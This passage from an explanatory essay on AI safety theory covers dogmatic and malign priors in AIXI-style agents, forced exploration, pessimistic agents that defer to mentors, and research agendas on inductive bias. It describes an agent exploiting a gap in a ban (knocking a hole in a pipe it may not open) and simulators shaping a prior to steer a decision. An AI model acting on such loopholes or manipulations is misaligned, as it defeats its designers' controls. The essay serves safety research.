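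For example, the bandit could have a third arm that the designer wants the agent to leave alone. The first arm pays 0.3, and the second is equally likely to pay 0.9 or 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, trying the second arm is worth 0.599, so the agent tries it and keeps pulling it if it pays 0.9. The agent values the third arm at no more than 0.0099, however high the arm's value is under ξ. With the original dogmatic prior, the agent would have stayed on the first arm and received 0.3.

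A designer can get nearly the same behaviour by removing the forbidden actions from the agent's options. This is usually better, because there is no threshold of poor rewards below which the agent will take them, and the method doesn't rely on a false belief that the agent could disprove by taking one by accident. The false belief also makes the agent less informative. If it assigns a 99% probability to ruin after pulling the third arm, it can't help anyone judge whether the ban is sensible.

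The prior does have one advantage: it can make hell follow an event instead of an action. A designer who wants no broken windows can't remove them from the agent's list of options, because the agent doesn't choose its percepts. But a prior can give most of its weight to an environment that gives no reward after a window breaks. The agent then treats a 1% risk of breaking one as roughly a 1% risk of losing all future reward. It will still take that risk for a large enough gain. For example, an option otherwise worth 0.5 is worth about 0.495 with a single 1% risk, which is still better than a riskless option worth 0.3. A reward function that actually gives no reward after a broken window has the same effect, and it still works on the next agent that has seen a window break.

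All these methods require somebody to describe what is forbidden, and the agent looks for the best plan the description allows. If the description forbids opening a valve but not knocking a hole in the pipe, the agent may knock a hole in the pipe.

### A learning phase or a better prior

The LessWrong discussion of the theorem began with a 2015 post by Stuart Armstrong. In that discussion, Dai wanted a better prior than a merely universal one, and suggested that a designer might somehow extract a particular person's prior and build it into an AI.

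Another participant, who was then working on a theory of "optimal predictors", thought the search for a correct prior was misguided and proposed a "pure learning" phase. Operators would override the agent's controls and make it produce many different outputs, so that it would learn that they don't lead to hell. If this went on for long enough, agents with different universal priors would end up with the same beliefs. The participant conceded that this would take far too long with a ridiculous prior, so some vague standard for good priors would still be necessary.

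Forced exploration can correct the simplest dogmatic prior, because a single forced departure from the prior's favoured policy refutes it. Dai asked how the operators would know when they had forced the agent to explore enough. He gave the example of a prior that puts a large weight on a world just like ours, except that many good things happen if somebody blows up the sun. No training phase could correct that prior, because the operators cannot blow up the sun to show the agent that nothing good follows.

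A prior can also include an environment in which departures from π are harmless during training, say for the first million steps, and lead to hell afterwards. A million steps of forced exploration would not change this environment's weight relative to the true one. Its program needs only about 20 extra bits to store the number of steps, so an ordinary machine gives it some weight, and a designer or an unlucky choice of machine can give it a great deal.

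Dai described a dilemma. An agent with a good prior explores as much as it should without being forced to, while a bad prior may contain hypotheses that survive the training and cause a disaster later. He allowed that a "semi-good" prior might reliably turn into a good one after some forced exploration, but he knew of no proposal for such a prior.

The other participant answered that even an AI with the right formula for its prior would at first use a distorted version, because it would not have had time to work out everything the formula implies. This is a good reason to have a learning phase, but it doesn't solve the problem of the sun, because Dai's agent would still be wrong after unlimited thought.

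Armstrong hoped for something between an agent that explores everything and probably destroys itself, and one that survives but stays trapped in its beliefs. He wanted a way to find the minimum rate of exploration that an agent needs. A critic replied that no such rate can be independent of the prior. Suppose two theories of physics fit all observations so far, and the only experiment that can distinguish them destroys the universe if the first is true. Whether to run the experiment depends on how probable the first theory is. Armstrong agreed that changing the rate is equivalent in theory to changing the prior, but thought that a suitable rate might be easier to find.

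Dai makes the stronger argument about hypotheses that no safe experiment can test. But under his conclusion the designer still has to find the better prior, and nobody in the discussion said how.

### Mentors and pessimism

A third approach is to supply the missing evidence from outside. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum post about the theorem on exploring until ruin, Cohen advises against letting an agent explore at all and says a person or some other trusted entity should explore for it. He and his co-authors call this "parenting".

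A reader asked why the lesson wasn't simply to use Bayes-optimal agents. Cohen replied that the simplest agent with a parent is Bayes-optimal, but that its prior determines how it balances learning against safety, and nothing guarantees that the balance is right. Parents can steer the agent towards situations where the choice between the two is less severe. Another reader compared this to small children, who survive their curiosity about electrical sockets and moving vehicles only because adults intervene.

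In the two-button example, a parent who knows what the right button does can raise the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.7 by telling the agent. But Cohen's post does not explain how the parent could have learned this safely. A reader objected that people can avoid exhaustive exploration because they know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow. Cohen answered that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction.

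In 2020 Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that combines a prior with a mentor. It updates its weights on world-models as a Bayesian would. Instead of averaging over all the models, it takes the most probable ones until their weights add up to more than some number β, such as 0.999, and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. A larger β brings in more models and makes the agent more pessimistic. At any step the agent may also defer to its mentor, who can be a human or a policy already known to be safe.

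Cohen and Hutter proved that, under an assumption about the class of models, a designer can make an agent pessimistic enough that it will never cause a kind of event that has not happened before, with probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. The designer doesn't have to specify which event to avoid. They also proved that the value of the agent's policy approaches at least that of the mentor's, while the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to 0.

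Pessimism can prevent an agent from trying something new. Suppose no window has ever broken, and consider the true model and a slightly longer one in which a broken window is followed by a reward of 0 forever. Both fit the record so far equally well. If the longer model needs ten extra bits and the agent has ruled out everything else, that model has a weight of 1/1,025, or a little under 0.001. A Bayes-optimal agent would almost ignore it. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.9995 can leave out models with a total weight of at most 0.0005, so it has to include this one, and its worst-case value for breaking a window is 0. The threat is the same as in a dogmatic prior, but it can be a thousand times less probable and still deter the agent, and it applies to anything unprecedented instead of to departures from one policy.

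If the mentor then breaks a window to let somebody out of a burning room, and rewards continue, the agent drops the longer model. The mentor therefore widens the range of actions the agent is willing to take. But the agent also avoids new actions that would be beneficial until somebody else has tried them.

Pessimism also offers some protection in Dai's example. Suppose the prior gives 0.99 to the world in which blowing up the sun is wonderful and 0.01 to ordinary physics. A Bayes-optimal agent might well blow it up. With β = 0.999, a pessimistic agent has to consider ordinary physics too, and it leaves the sun alone because it judges its options by their worst case. But if ordinary physics had a weight of only 0.0001, the agent could reach β without considering it, so a designer needs some confidence in the prior to choose β sensibly.

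The guarantee about the mentor's value holds only in the limit. Plaut and colleagues bound the losses during learning for Markov decision processes, including ones with irreversible mistakes. Their agent asks a mentor for help and applies what it learns to similar states. Both its regret and the number of times it asks grow more slowly than the number of steps. The assumption that similar states call for similar behaviour partly takes the place of a prior.

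### Priors that are dogmatic by accident

A designer can end up with a dogmatic prior without wanting one. This can happen through a bad choice of universal Turing machine, or through records of agents that all followed the same policy, if the designer mistakes the absence of departures from that policy for evidence against departing from it. A stranger possibility, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and others have argued for, is that Solomonoff's prior already contains hypotheses that somebody has designed to manipulate whoever uses it. Matolcsi (2026) gives a short version of the argument in *Probabilities are not the right concept*.

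Some of the programs in a universal prior compute an entire universe and read off what an observer at a particular place in it observes. The observer may be a living creature or a mind in a computer simulation. Matolcsi points out that we seem to live in the crucial millennium of our species, in which it either spreads to many planets or dies out. Only a minute share of a universe's usable energy ever powers biological minds in that position, while an advanced civilisation could capture a large share. He argues that if there is a one-in-a-billion chance that such a civilisation spends a billionth of its energy on simulating minds in a crucial millennium, the simulated minds vastly outweigh the biological ones.

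A rough calculation supports the comparison of energy. Eight billion people use about 8 × 10^11 watts to stay alive, and the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26. A millennium is about a ten-millionth of the Sun's lifetime. The share is therefore about 2 × 10^(−22), and counting the stars without life would make it smaller still. Matolcsi multiplies one billionth by another to get 10^(−18), which is about 5,000 times as much. His assumption about what advanced civilisations would want is harder to check.

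If he is right, the agent's forecasts at an important moment depend largely on what the simulators decide to show next. They could choose it to influence a decision that somebody outside the simulation makes with the same prior. A prior open to this kind of influence is called malign. Like the hell environment in a dogmatic prior, a malign hypothesis fits the whole history and differs from the truth only at the important moment.

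One reply relies on Solomonoff's error bound. Suppose the malign hypotheses together have 1,000 times the weight of the true one. They can then cause at most nine errors on a binary, deterministic sequence, by the halving argument behind the bound. Nine errors hardly matter in routine forecasting, but even one can do serious harm if it leads to an irreversible action, and simulators would choose such a moment. Kosoy has developed a form of learning in which the agent delegates the decision to an adviser in this situation.

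Another reply disputes how much weight the prior gives to malign programs. Such a program has to specify a universe and the place in it where the output appears. The simulators must also guess which universal machine the user of the prior has chosen and which observations to imitate. Nobody can calculate whether all this takes fewer bits than describing the observer's surroundings directly, and the answer may depend on the machine. The argument is therefore uncertain, but a designer still can't be sure that the prior is safe.

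Matolcsi thinks malignity affects every formal prior he can come up with. In practice, he mostly acts as if he were outside a simulation, and when a question becomes too strange, he asks what decision depends on it instead of assigning a probability. A designer who built this attitude into an agent would be weighting each world by how much it matters, as Dai suggests.

### Current research on priors and inductive bias

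Neural networks have no explicit prior, but their inductive biases, which are preferences for some functions over others, play a similar role in determining how they behave on inputs unlike their training data. Infinitely many functions fit the same data, and the training method, architecture and order of the data all affect which one a network learns. Two networks can therefore give the same outputs on every training example and different outputs elsewhere, just as ξ and the hell environment differ only once the agent deviates from π.

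In its research agenda *Learning Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute asks which choices of training method and architecture favour helpful over deceptive behaviour, and how theory could help engineer good biases. It also asks for a computable prior that favours simple hypotheses and allows Bayes-optimal planning in time polynomial in the description length. Kosoy's hardness result shows that, unless P = NP, an arbitrary list of small decision processes with traps won't allow such planning, so the hypotheses need some structure that makes planning easier.

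UK AISI also lists the problem of finding an algorithm with sublinear regret even when the environment contains traps and lies outside the class of hypotheses. The agenda suggests password-guessing games as a test. If a wrong password leads to hell, an agent with no hint cannot keep its regret low relative to a player who knows the password, for the same reason as in Hutter's pair of environments. A useful bound therefore has to assume that the agent gets some help, or compare it with a player who knows less.

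AIXI Labs, a safety organisation with funding from the institute's Alignment Project, announced in 2026 that it would study risks and safeguards in variants of AIXI and then test the results on agents built from language models. It has not proposed a particular prior. Its work on safeguards takes Cohen's conservative agents as a model. It considers generalisation around traps the central question, and textbook reinforcement learning avoids this question by assuming that agents can always recover. It also points out that someone who fully understood how neural networks generalise would still have to choose the right generalisation.

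The organisation expects reinforcement learners with long horizons to become more like AIXI as they grow more powerful, though it says this claim needs a more rigorous argument. One critic of the plan doubts the comparison because AIXI maximises reward, whereas developers use reward as a signal to produce the behaviour they want, and may keep changing their training methods until it does.
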